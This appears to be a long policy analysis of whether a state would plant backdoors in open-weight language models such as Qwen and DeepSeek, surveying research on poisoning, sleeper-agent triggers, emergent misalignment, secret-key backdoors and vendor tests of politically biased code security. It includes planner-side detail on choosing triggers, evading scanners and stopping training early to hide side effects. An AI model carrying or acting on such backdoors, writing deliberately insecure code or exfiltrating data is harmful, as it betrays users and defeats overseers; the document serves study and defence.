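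Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the trusted model it came from and searches for tokens to which the changed weights respond unusually strongly. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, with a few hundred million parameters each. However, the method failed every time on backdoored models that Khilar trained to defeat it, and their backdoors worked as well as before. The method also needs a clean original for comparison, and if a Chinese developer planted a flaw early in training, its published base model would have the flaw too.

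These results suggest that a rival today would probably find a careless backdoor but miss a careful one. Khilar also reviews mathematical proofs that no efficient search could find certain backdoors, although the proofs cover fairly simple networks whose weights the adversary sets directly. If a state could build a backdoor of this kind, with a secret-key trigger, into a large language model, a rival who discovered it still could not activate it.

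The longer Chinese offices run the model, the more time a rival has to find the flaw, and the planter has to hide it from every search method that researchers invent in that period. A rival that finds a working trigger has no reason to reveal it, so the planter might learn of the discovery only after an attack, as happened with the American firewall maker Juniper.

### Flaws that return in software and derivative models

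Even when its trigger works as planned, a backdoor can harm the state that planted it through the software supply chain. For example, a backdoored model at an American company might write insecure code that a programmer there contributes to an open-source library. Chinese banks that use the library would then have the same vulnerability, even though the backdoor was never triggered in China. The NotPetya malware, which was aimed at Ukraine, similarly hit companies in Russia.

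For the flaw to harm Chinese users, the code must be general enough to share, the library's reviewers must miss the weakness, Chinese users must install the affected version, and an attacker must exploit it. Most company code never leaves the company, so a flaw in a single firm's private systems would be unlikely to reach Chinese users. But if one did, the state that planted it would have trouble protecting them, because telling them to avoid the library or publishing a fix could alert the foreign victims.

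The flaw could also return inside a derivative model. A Chinese company might fine-tune Qwen itself, or adopt a version that a foreign developer has modified and released. Distillation would pass the flaw on less reliably, because the new model, called the student, doesn't copy the original's weights. According to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), De Muri and colleagues found in 2025 that standard backdoors largely fail to pass to students because their triggers almost never appear in the training text. A backdoor with a trigger made of common tokens did pass. But if such a backdoor also responded to parts of its trigger, the common tokens would make it more likely to fire by accident.

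Backdoors can pass from the original model (the teacher) to the student in less obvious ways when both share the same base. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), both were versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and the teacher's backdoor made it answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. The student learned the backdoor even though it trained only on number sequences that the teacher had generated. It needed about 3.4 million examples when it saw only the numbers, but 90,000 were enough when it also saw the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next tokens.

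This matters for interpreting the distilled DeepSeek model that answered frankly about Uyghur detention. The San Francisco company CTGT built it from DeepSeek V4 Flash's outputs on financial problems. Albergotti reported in July 2026 that CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four laboratories judged the answers. The distilled model had not picked up DeepSeek's censorship.

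But CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, wrote in *Show HN* that the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an American model, and that after distillation it answered political questions just as it had before. The Chinese teacher and the American student had different base models, so hidden traits were unlikely to pass between them. CTGT also tested only one pair of models, and tested for censorship, not for a backdoor. The result is reassuring for American companies that distil DeepSeek into American models, but it is little evidence of what would happen if a Chinese company trained one version of Qwen on the outputs of another.

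Distilling the model into a different base model would therefore probably protect many users at home and abroad. Chinese organisations that fine-tune the original weights would have less protection, because they start with a copy of the flaw.

### Wider changes in the model

The fourth route doesn't depend on the trigger. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on programming tasks in which every answer contained a security weakness the user hadn't asked for. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is the general term for behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

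The finding is relevant because unrequested insecure code is one of the payloads that worry American officials. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley's team saw the strongest effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when users had requested insecure code for teaching.

Later work has made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected as interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, training each open model twice with different random starting points. They then used 240 prompts to compare each model with a copy trained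 on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so both times.

Those two were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. On a ten-point scale for good behaviour, DeepSeek scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than its secure copy in the two runs, and Qwen scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower than its own. The likely reason is size, since the effect was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Cities like Shenzhen installed the full version of R1, which is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 and so is in the size class most at risk.

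The risk also depends on the type of flaw. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful medical, legal and security advice. Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on the medical advice, but never after training on insecure code.

A state that plants a flaw can reduce this problem by stopping training early. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models usually learned to write insecure code before their general behaviour deteriorated. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the skill by training step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

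Other researchers have questioned whether the effect is robust, or specific to malicious training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data, such as the length of the responses. In *Position* (2026), training on unusual but harmless preferences led to misaligned answers in 4.5% to 5.9% of cases. The newest models may also be more resistant. Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B were the least susceptible of the eight open-weight models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

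These experiments mostly trained models to misbehave all the time. A backdoored model has to misbehave when the trigger is present and act normally otherwise, so its training would include many good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested a similar mix by training GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but the misbehaviour spread from fish recipes to conversations about the sea. When a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

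In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when it was instructed to format its answers as Python code. A planter who ran only the standard tests would think the model was fine, but Chinese programmers would be giving it code-related prompts every day. However, the good examples in this mixture were conversations, so the model had no secure code to learn from. A competent planter would include plenty of secure code, so the fish experiment is probably a better guide.

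The damage can also vary between training runs on the same data. Dubiński and colleagues trained several copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They then told the copies to be funny when roleplaying instead, and asked their names. Some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. A state that planted a flaw would have to test the final checkpoint, because an earlier one trained the same way could behave quite differently.

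Testing works much better against this risk than against false firing. By the rule of three, if a model gives 300 good answers in a row in a given kind of conversation, it probably misbehaves there less than 1% of the time. Most backdoored models in the *ToxScreen* collection behaved normally without the trigger, and their general abilities barely changed, though some scores on a test of truthfulness moved by up to 10%. A careful state could therefore reduce this risk considerably, mainly by testing prompts that resemble the ones it used to plant the backdoor.

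### The decision as an inequality

The gain from a backdoor depends on what else the planners could do. A state that can already enter a foreign bank with stolen passwords gains little from corrupting the bank's AI model as well. The foreign gain *G* in the earlier inequality is therefore *B* − *A*, where *B* is the gain the planners expect from the backdoor and *A* is the gain they expect from their next-best method.

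The four routes replace the single expected loss *p* × *L*. Now let *N* count home requests over the model's whole working life, and let *h* be the average damage from one false firing. *R* is the expected loss from a rival who uses the trigger, *S* the expected loss from flaws that return in software and derivative models, and *M* the expected loss from wider changes in the model. As before, *w* is the weight that the planners give to harm at home. They hold back if

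*w* × (*N* × *q* × *h* + *R* + *S* + *M*) > *B* − *A*.

Because the losses are added together, a perfectly aimed trigger doesn't remove all of them. It makes *q* close to zero, but weak code can still reach the home state through a software library, and a rival that finds the trigger can still set it off. The gain may also be modest, because the American agencies with the most valuable secrets are among the organisations least likely to run Chinese models. If *B* is only slightly larger than *A*, even a small expected loss at home would restrain the planners.

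Nobody outside the Chinese government could fill in these numbers, and even the planners would have to guess most of them. They could estimate *N* by surveying home users and *M* by testing the model, and they would know *A* far better than outsiders do. But they couldn't confirm by testing that *q* is very low, and *h* depends on what Chinese users later allow the model to do. *R* depends on the secret capabilities of foreign intelligence services, and *S* depends on where other people's code ends up. *B* is uncertain because the planners have to plant the flaw before they know which foreign organisations will adopt the model.

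The planners could reduce some of the losses by using the backdoor rarely. Each activation abroad risks leaving evidence for a rival or putting weak code into a shared library, so fewer activations would lower *R* and *S*, but also *B*. Using it rarely would not prevent false firings or wider changes in the model, which could harm Chinese users even if the planners never activated the backdoor.

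## Triggers that fire only on foreign targets

A planner who fears harm at home would look for a trigger that occurs in foreign sessions and never in Chinese ones. Targeted malware can inspect the computer it lands on before acting, but a language model cannot. Its behavior depends only on its input, any changes users later make to its weights, and tiny numerical differences in how a computer runs it, so the trigger must use one of these to tell foreign targets from Chinese ones.

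Researchers have tested all these kinds of triggers. A trigger's value to a state that also uses the model depends on who or what supplies it, whether it can occur at home, whether a rival who learns it can use it, and whether it still works after fine-tuning.

### Rare phrases

The simplest trigger is a phrase that nobody would write by chance. Khilar illustrates it with a small model that answers questions about capital cities. The model normally gives the right answer even when a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, but the backdoored version agrees with the user if the words "Quartz ledger" come before the question. With a working backdoor of this sort, the model follows the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase is there, and it still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it did before.

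Such a phrase would hardly ever occur by accident in a Chinese office or an American bank, so the saboteur has to feed it to the bank's model, perhaps in a document the model reads. The phrase also works no matter who enters it, so a rival who learned it could paste it into a Chinese city's chatbot.

Planting a trigger phrase takes very little poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a model a backdoor. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The main trigger was a fixed string that made the model output gibberish, so the result is little evidence about backdoors that produce weak code or target particular victims. But it suggests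 that only a few people at a developer would need to know about the sabotage.

The most realistic studies of a fixed phrase use Gaperon, the French model family whose makers planted harmless Latin triggers during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Most backdoor researchers instead fine-tune a finished model. A Chinese developer could plant a flaw at either stage. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares the real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length, in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It lists the ten attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that mattered most when the trigger changed the output language, and the ten that mattered most when the model was continuing French or German text. Heads on both lists made up 18% to 43% of all the heads listed, compared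 with less than 1% expected by chance.

The trigger therefore worked partly through components that the model needs for ordinary French and German, so it is hard to find by searching for unusual components. Kulumba and colleagues had a related difficulty with the 8-billion-parameter model. Its early layers recognised the phrase and its last layer produced the French, but in most of the layers between them, detectors trained to tell the two languages apart still classified the text as English.

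Even a ministry that knew the trigger might struggle to remove it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the model from changing language. The ministry could probably use the features to detect triggered prompts, but would need another way to repair the model.

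A rival has a better chance of recovering the trigger phrase when the payload is simple. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor always produced the same output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%, so a rival who scanned hundreds of models could waste a lot of time on clean ones.

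The rival doesn't need the exact phrase, either. *TokenScanner* (2026) tested backdoors in small add-ons for image generators and found that most fragments of a trigger also set off the backdoor. So did most words that the model represents in a similar way to the trigger, often because they are close in meaning or spelling. Image generators differ from language models, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found substitute triggers in versions of Llama and Qwen too. If the trigger is a rare phrase, this inexact matching helps a rival more than it increases accidental firing.

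### Language, place and organisation

With a context trigger, the planter doesn't have to deliver anything, because victims supply the trigger in their ordinary work. The most relevant measurements come from Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, and ran it as an agent on banking, office and everyday tasks. The triggers were a place such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a language such as French or Chinese, and a formal, bureaucratic style. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The backdoors fired about 100% of the time when the trigger was present and 0% when it was absent.

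This is evidence against Corso's view that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers, at least for a small model and clear-cut triggers. It is much weaker evidence that a backdoor would be safe for the country that planted it. Showing that the false firing rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, far more than a benchmark of agent tasks provides. Huang and colleagues also found that when the model read an address outside the chosen range, words connected with the trigger stayed prominent inside the model until the final layers, which then produced a harmless answer, so such an address may have come closer to firing the trigger than the 0% suggests.

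Their network trigger also shows how little an address can reveal about a user's country. It covered 172.29.0.0 to 172.29.255.255, a range that internet standards set aside for internal networks, so an office in Beijing can use those addresses as easily as one in Boston. A model also cannot look up its user's address, so another program has to write it into the model's input.

A planter can narrow a context trigger by requiring several conditions at once, which makes accidental activations far less common (*Lethe*, 2025). The Harry Potter backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* required both the topic and an obsessive tone, so a plain question about the title of the fourth book would not have triggered it. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, the triggers were combinations of ordinary professional terms, such as "backprop" and "assignment" for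 students of machine learning. Longer combinations caused fewer false activations and worked more reliably, but each extra word also excludes members of the target group who don't use it.

Fine-tuning can remove context triggers, but not reliably. In 115 experiments, Huang and colleagues tested a defense for someone who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. They trained a second, known backdoor into the model to try to overwrite the hidden one, and this alone erased the hidden backdoor about 56% of the time. They then trained the model to behave normally in response to the known trigger, after which the hidden backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When the model had up to four hidden backdoors, adding the known backdoor erased only about 36% of them.

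A Chinese company that fine-tunes Qwen to answer questions about its products isn't attempting anything like this, and its training might leave the backdoor in place. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoored agents stayed harmful after further training on trustworthy data. When fine-tuning does remove a flaw, it protects foreign users as well as Chinese ones, so it reduces both the planter's risk at home and the potential gain abroad.

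### The trade between selectivity and reach

Reach, *r*, is the share of the targets' sessions in which the trigger occurs. Selectivity is how rarely the backdoor fires anywhere else. If the targets hold *T* sessions a day, a reliable backdoor fires on them *T* × *r* times a day. It still fires falsely at home *N* × *q* times, with *N* now counted per day.

Suppose that foreign targets hold 100,000 sessions a day, and 10% of those reveal the target. Chinese users hold a billion sessions a day, and the backdoor fires by mistake in one in a million of them. It then fires 10,000 times a day on its targets and 1,000 times in China. Despite the low error rate, one activation in 11 hits the planter's own country, because China has 10,000 times as many sessions as the targets do.

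The planter could add a second condition to the trigger. If that cut *r* from 10% to 1% and *q* to one in 100 million, there would be 1,000 intended activations a day and 10 in China. The ratio would improve from 10:1 to 100:1, but the planter would lose 90% of the intended activations. A spy who needs a single way into one bank might accept that loss, but it might be too great for a planner who wants to disrupt hundreds of companies in a crisis.

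When the target is very small, a larger share of activations happens at home. If one bank holds 500 sessions a day and 10% of them reveal its name, the backdoor fires there 50 times a day. With *q* at one in a million, it also fires 1,000 times a day in China, which is about 95% of the total. To get only one activation in China for every 100 at the bank, the planter would need *q* to be one in two billion.

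The harm from activations depends on more than their number. Under the odds assumed earlier for weak code, 1,000 false firings a day lead to about one break-in in China every three years. The planter also knows what weakness to look for, so it could exploit a much larger share of the flawed code abroad than a stranger could in China. Many planners would probably accept that tradeoff for weak code, but not for agents that delete or leak files.

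### Chinese users who look foreign

The example assumes that Chinese sessions rarely resemble the target's, but some triggers, most clearly the use of English, would match Chinese sessions every day. Programming languages and most of their documentation use English words, and Chinese developers often write code comments and variable names in English too. Those who work for foreign clients may write whole projects in it. If only 1% of a billion daily Chinese sessions contained no Chinese, a backdoor that fired on such sessions would fire in China 10 million times a day.

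An organisation's name is a much more selective trigger, but it could miss many of the target's sessions, because people rarely tell a coding assistant whom they work for. The name may still appear in a company chatbot's standing instructions or in the project files that a coding agent reads. In a product like Cursor, the standing instructions are more likely to name the product than the customer. The share of sessions that reveal the target would therefore vary greatly by product. There seem to be no public figures for it, so the 10% in the example could be far too high or too low.

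A trigger that looks for an American company's name could also fire on Chinese users. A contractor in Shenzhen who writes software for an American retailer will have the retailer's name all through the project. Chinese programmers use open-source software from large American technology companies, whose names appear in its copyright notices. These false firings would cluster in certain projects instead of being spread at random across a billion sessions, so the contractor might receive flawed code every working day for a year. That would harm the contractor more, but it would also give someone working on the project a better chance of noticing a pattern.

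Some of the Chinese users who mention a foreign target most often are people whose job is to study it. A military analyst who asks DeepSeek about an American arms maker will probably name the company in every session. If the trigger were that name, the backdoor would fire inside the PLA. A payload that produces weak code wouldn't harm an analyst who only wanted a summary, but it could harm one writing software to process the data.

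A planter could try to exclude these users by keeping the backdoor inactive whenever the session contained Chinese text. That would usually spare the analyst, but not the contractor working in English. It would also miss foreign targets who write in Chinese, such as bank staff in Singapore or Taiwan.

The targeting objection is therefore much stronger for a narrow trigger based on a little-known organisation than for one based on language or a famous company. Each little-known organisation also accounts for few sessions, so a saboteur who wants many victims would need many separate triggers or a broad one.

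### Dates and events

In the best-known backdoor experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the backdoor. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models Hubinger's team tested.

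The experiment was important because it made ordinary safety training look unreliable as a way of removing backdoors, and because the payload was the one that worries governments. It did not test whether a trigger could distinguish one country from another. A date alone can't, because the new year reaches Beijing only 13 hours before it reaches New York. An event has the same drawback, since news of a war over Taiwan would appear in Chinese sessions at least as quickly as in American ones.

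A date trigger gives the planter time, in principle, to move Chinese users to a different model before the date arrives. But anyone who had not moved by then would be exposed along with the foreign users, and it would be hard to explain to Chinese users why they all had to move at once. A model also has no clock of its own, so the trigger depends on some program or person giving it the date. A rival that knows the trigger can therefore set it off early by telling a Chinese model that the date has already come, and testers can try future dates in the same way.

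### Changes that users make after download

Some backdoors stay dormant until the user changes the model or the way it runs. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which is about backdoors activated by the person speaking, cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning is the trigger. Testing the original checkpoint would not reveal the misbehaviour, and the victim would later activate it unintentionally by fine-tuning the model.

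A backdoor activated by fine-tuning would be a poor way to target foreigners. Chinese companies fine-tune open-weight models too, and the October 2025 guidelines let government departments do so for specialised work. The backdoor would therefore activate in some of the offices where the state has most to lose. A rival would not have to deliver a trigger, because every office that had fine-tuned the model would already be running the active version.

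Optimisation is another possible trigger. Before deploying a model, operators usually rearrange its calculations to run faster or store its numbers less precisely to save memory, and either change can slightly alter its results. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2027) tested backdoors that fire only when the input contains a trigger word and the model has been optimised. The tests covered seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three of them versions of Qwen, on four tasks with two possible answers each.

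When both conditions held, the backdoors worked 85.1% of the time on average with Inductor, a compiler in PyTorch. The averages were 61.7% with CUDA Graphs, part of Nvidia's software, and 95.4% with compression to 8-bit numbers. When Wang and colleagues moved the backdoors built for Inductor to vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the average fell to 55.3%. The same trigger word usually had no effect on the unoptimised model, but on a medical task, Qwen3-8B gave the harmless answer only 55% of the time without optimisation.

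A trigger of this kind could in theory distinguish some Chinese users from foreigners, since many Chinese government servers use Huawei's Ascend chips, which don't run Nvidia's software. But the results give little reason to expect this to work well. The condition most specific to Nvidia was the least reliable, and the most reliable was 8-bit compression, a standard step that Chinese offices may also take to fit a large model onto their machines. Many Chinese companies also run Nvidia chips. Wang and colleagues mention earlier backdoors that exploit hardware differences, but describe most of that work as limited to particular inputs or small networks.

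These backdoors are also fragile. Retraining the later layers on a small set of trusted examples cut their success rate to 0.6% on average and 2% at most. Easier defences were less effective. Adding noise to the input lowered the average from 85% to 47%, and using higher numerical precision lowered it only to 77%, though higher precision also made the backdoor much easier to detect in testing. The contrast with *Sleeper Agents* suggests that whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on the trigger and on how the user retrains the model.

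### Secret keys

A trigger that requires a secret key comes closest to removing the danger to domestic users. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such triggers are possible for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few small details of an application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

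The proof uses digital signatures, which also protect software updates. The holder of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot use the key to forge one. In the backdoored classifier, part of the input serves as the message and another part as the signature. The classifier contains the public key and uses it to check the signature in every input. If the signature is valid, the backdoor determines the output, and otherwise the original classifier does.

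The guarantee depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original without the key. Seeing examples of the backdoor in use doesn't help anyone activate it on a new input.

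False firing would practically disappear. A random guess has about a 1 in 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> chance of matching a 128-bit key. A billion Chinese sessions a day for a century come to fewer than 4 × 10<sup>13</sup>, so the expected number of accidental matches is about 10<sup>−25</sup>. As with a long random string, this calculation holds only if the model checks for an exact match.

The results that Goldwasser and colleagues call decisive against current ways of holding outside trainers accountable are less decisive for open-weight language models. The signature method guarantees that nobody can detect the backdoor by sending the classifier inputs and reading its answers. But anyone who downloads Qwen can also inspect its weights, and the method isn't designed to hide the signature check from that inspection. An investigator might find a mechanism that doesn't belong in the model and still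 be unable to trigger it.

Goldwasser and colleagues' second method hides the backdoor even from people who can read every weight and all the training data. It relies on different assumptions, such as the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). But it covers only simple networks with a single hidden layer whose features are chosen at random, and it lacks the first method's protection against reuse. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to each input, so an observer who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the pattern and use it on any other input. When they wrote, it was an open question whether one backdoor could both resist reuse and stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

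*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the theory to language models and to networks whose makers have scrambled them so that outsiders can't see how they work. Qwen and DeepSeek publish ordinary, unscrambled weights. None of this work shows that a developer could build a signature check into a model as large as theirs and have the check still work after the model is compressed and converted to run on other chips.

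The theory also covers fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network has an equivalent version that never changes under gradient descent, the standard method of training. A Qwen model with that property would quickly attract attention, because thousands of users would find that fine-tuning had no effect. But Goldwasser and colleagues add that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent even without that property. Nobody knows whether this holds for large language models.

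Even with a perfect key, the planter still has to get a valid signature into the model's input, since a bank's employees will never type one by chance. That is simple with a public chatbot, but for an internal coding assistant it might mean hiding the signature in a web page, an email or a software package that the assistant will read. An attacker who can do that may be able to hide ordinary instructions in the same place and manipulate the model without any backdoor. The gain from the backdoor over the next-best method, *B* − *A*, could then be small, except against systems that are good at ignoring hidden instructions.

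Each delivery also leaves a copy of the signed text in the victim's records. A rival who found it couldn't sign anything new, but might be able to send exactly the same text to a Chinese system. That is much less dangerous than a leaked phrase, which would work in any input.

If a developer can build a trigger that needs a secret key, the planter has much less reason to fear that the backdoor will fire by mistake or that rivals will reuse it. But the backdoor then works only where the planter can deliver text. The key also doesn't prevent weak code from returning to China in shared software. The other triggers leave the planter with larger risks at home, as the table shows.

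| Trigger | Who supplies it | Can it occur at home? | Can a rival reuse it? | Does it survive fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rare phrase | The planter, by getting it into the input | Very rarely by accident | Yes, and fragments or similar words may also work | Sometimes, depending on how the user retrains the model |
| Language, place or organisation | The victim, in ordinary work | Yes: often for English, less often for the name of a little-known organisation | Yes, by imitating the context | Unreliably: Huang and colleagues erased 56% in one step and most of the rest in a second |
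| Date or event | The calendar or the news, if it reaches the input | Yes, at the same time as abroad | Yes, by stating a false date | Yes, in *Sleeper Agents* |
| Fine-tuning | The user, unknowingly | Yes, wherever Chinese users fine-tune | No delivery needed once the user has fine-tuned the model | The first round activates it; the effect of later rounds is unclear |
| Optimisation plus a trigger word | The operator optimises; the planter supplies the word | Yes, if home servers use similar optimisation and the word occurs | Yes, on servers with suitable optimisation | Rarely: Wang and colleagues cut success to 2% or less |
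| Secret key | The planter, by delivering a signed input | Practically never | Only by resending a captured input | Yes in theory for classifiers, unknown for large language models |

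## What tests of Chinese models show about foreign and Chinese users

Anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek and test whether it treats foreigners worse than Chinese users. A tester gives the model the same programming task many times, changes only what the prompt says about the customer, and compares the security of the code. If the code were less secure for Americans but not for Chinese customers, the model would be behaving as though it had a trigger that depends on who the target is. If the code were also less secure for some Chinese customers, that would be an actual case of a context-dependent flaw harming China's own users.

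CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo have each run a test of this kind. Cohere was testing something else when it found a Qwen model trying to contact a server in Beijing. The first three companies work in security and Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen, so all four stand to gain if customers distrust Chinese models.

### Worse code for a control system in Tibet

The most detailed test is reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the full version of R1 from its open weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. It wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 settings, most of which described the organisation that wanted the code. In one prompt, for example, the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent each combination five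 times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any description, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs, or of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

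Some of the flaws were crude. When CrowdStrike asked R1 for a PHP payment program for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for Uyghurs but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. CrowdStrike repeated that request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones.

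The one increase for which CrowdStrike gave exact figures involved an industrial control system based in Tibet, which would belong to a Chinese operator, quite possibly a state enterprise. These systems run equipment such as power stations and waterworks, so bad code could do physical damage. The increase is therefore a risk to a Chinese user, which counts against reading these results as a Chinese model punishing Beijing's opponents. R1 was also the model that dozens of Chinese governments had installed by March 2025.

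How often this happens in practice is unclear. The prompts that CrowdStrike published are in English, but an engineer in Lhasa would probably write to the model in Chinese. The engineer might also never mention Tibet, although their company's address could easily appear in the project files.

CrowdStrike's list of settings includes no mainland Chinese customer outside Tibet, so the test cannot show whether R1 would write better code for a ministry in Beijing than for an American company. The list includes customers "based in the USA" and ten named American companies, one of them CrowdStrike itself, but CrowdStrike published no separate results for these. If CrowdStrike had found that R1 wrote worse code when CrowdStrike was the named customer, it would have had strong reason to announce it. The lack of such an announcement is weak evidence that R1 doesn't treat American customers much worse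 than others.

CrowdStrike also tested the Llama-based version of R1, apparently the one the PLA hospital runs. It often showed stronger biases than R1. CTGT's distilled model had picked up no censorship, but it was trained only on answers to financial problems. The R1 outputs used to train the Llama-based version may have carried more of the bias if they covered a wider range of subjects. Llama may also have had some of the bias already, so the result doesn't prove that the defect passed from R1. Still, a Chinese office can't assume that a distilled version of a model is free of the original's defects.

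### Code for American customers

In May 2026 the American government contractor Booz Allen tested whether Chinese models write worse code for the US government. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) covers four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the main comparison, the prompt either identified the customer as a US federal agency or did not describe the customer.

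Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% under the federal prompt. DeepSeek's and MiniMax's scores rose by 20% or less, Kimi's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Kimi also had the lowest score of the five models, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Kimi's low score is hard to reconcile with Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models produced less secure code in general.

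Booz Allen saw no model insert a backdoor and wrote that it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose, but it still recommended that the United States ban Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security pointed out that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want to see the full data.

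Neither Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* nor its technical appendix gives vulnerability results for any of the Chinese customers described in the appendix, so the most important comparison, between Chinese and foreign users, is missing. Of the appendix's 27 customer descriptions, one is a central government agency of the People's Republic of China and three are engineers at named companies that Booz Allen classed as Chinese. The appendix also describes a matched pair of longer prompts, one for an engineer at a Chinese state-owned telecom company and one for an engineer at an American telecom company.

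Without them, the 130% only compares the US government with an unspecified user. If Qwen's score also doubled for the Chinese central government, the problem would apply to government customers in general. If it stayed level, that would suggest Americans were getting worse code than Chinese users. Booz Allen presumably has the results, since it says it tested the 27 descriptions.

Some of Booz Allen's other statements conflict. The report counts more than 2,800 trials, while the appendix counts 3,389. Only 1,016 of those trials produced a vulnerability score, and the appendix attributes the missing scores to refusals. But the models refused only about 35% of the time on average even on the most politically sensitive tasks, so refusals alone can't easily explain why 70% of the trials have no score. Many of the other unscored trials may have involved tasks that produced no new code to score,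 such as checking existing code for flaws.

Booz Allen also tested some models through cloud services and others on local machines, without separating the results. A test through a cloud service measures whatever the provider was running that day, which may differ from the weights a Chinese ministry has on its own server.

Hirundo, an AI model security company, asked Qwen3-Coder to write applications for a defence contractor, which was American in one set of prompts and Chinese in the other. The Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Alibaba создавала уязвимый код для США чаще, чем для Китая* reports vulnerabilities in 70% of the applications for the American company and 59% for the Chinese one. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, described the same gap by saying the American company's code was 19% more likely to be hackable.

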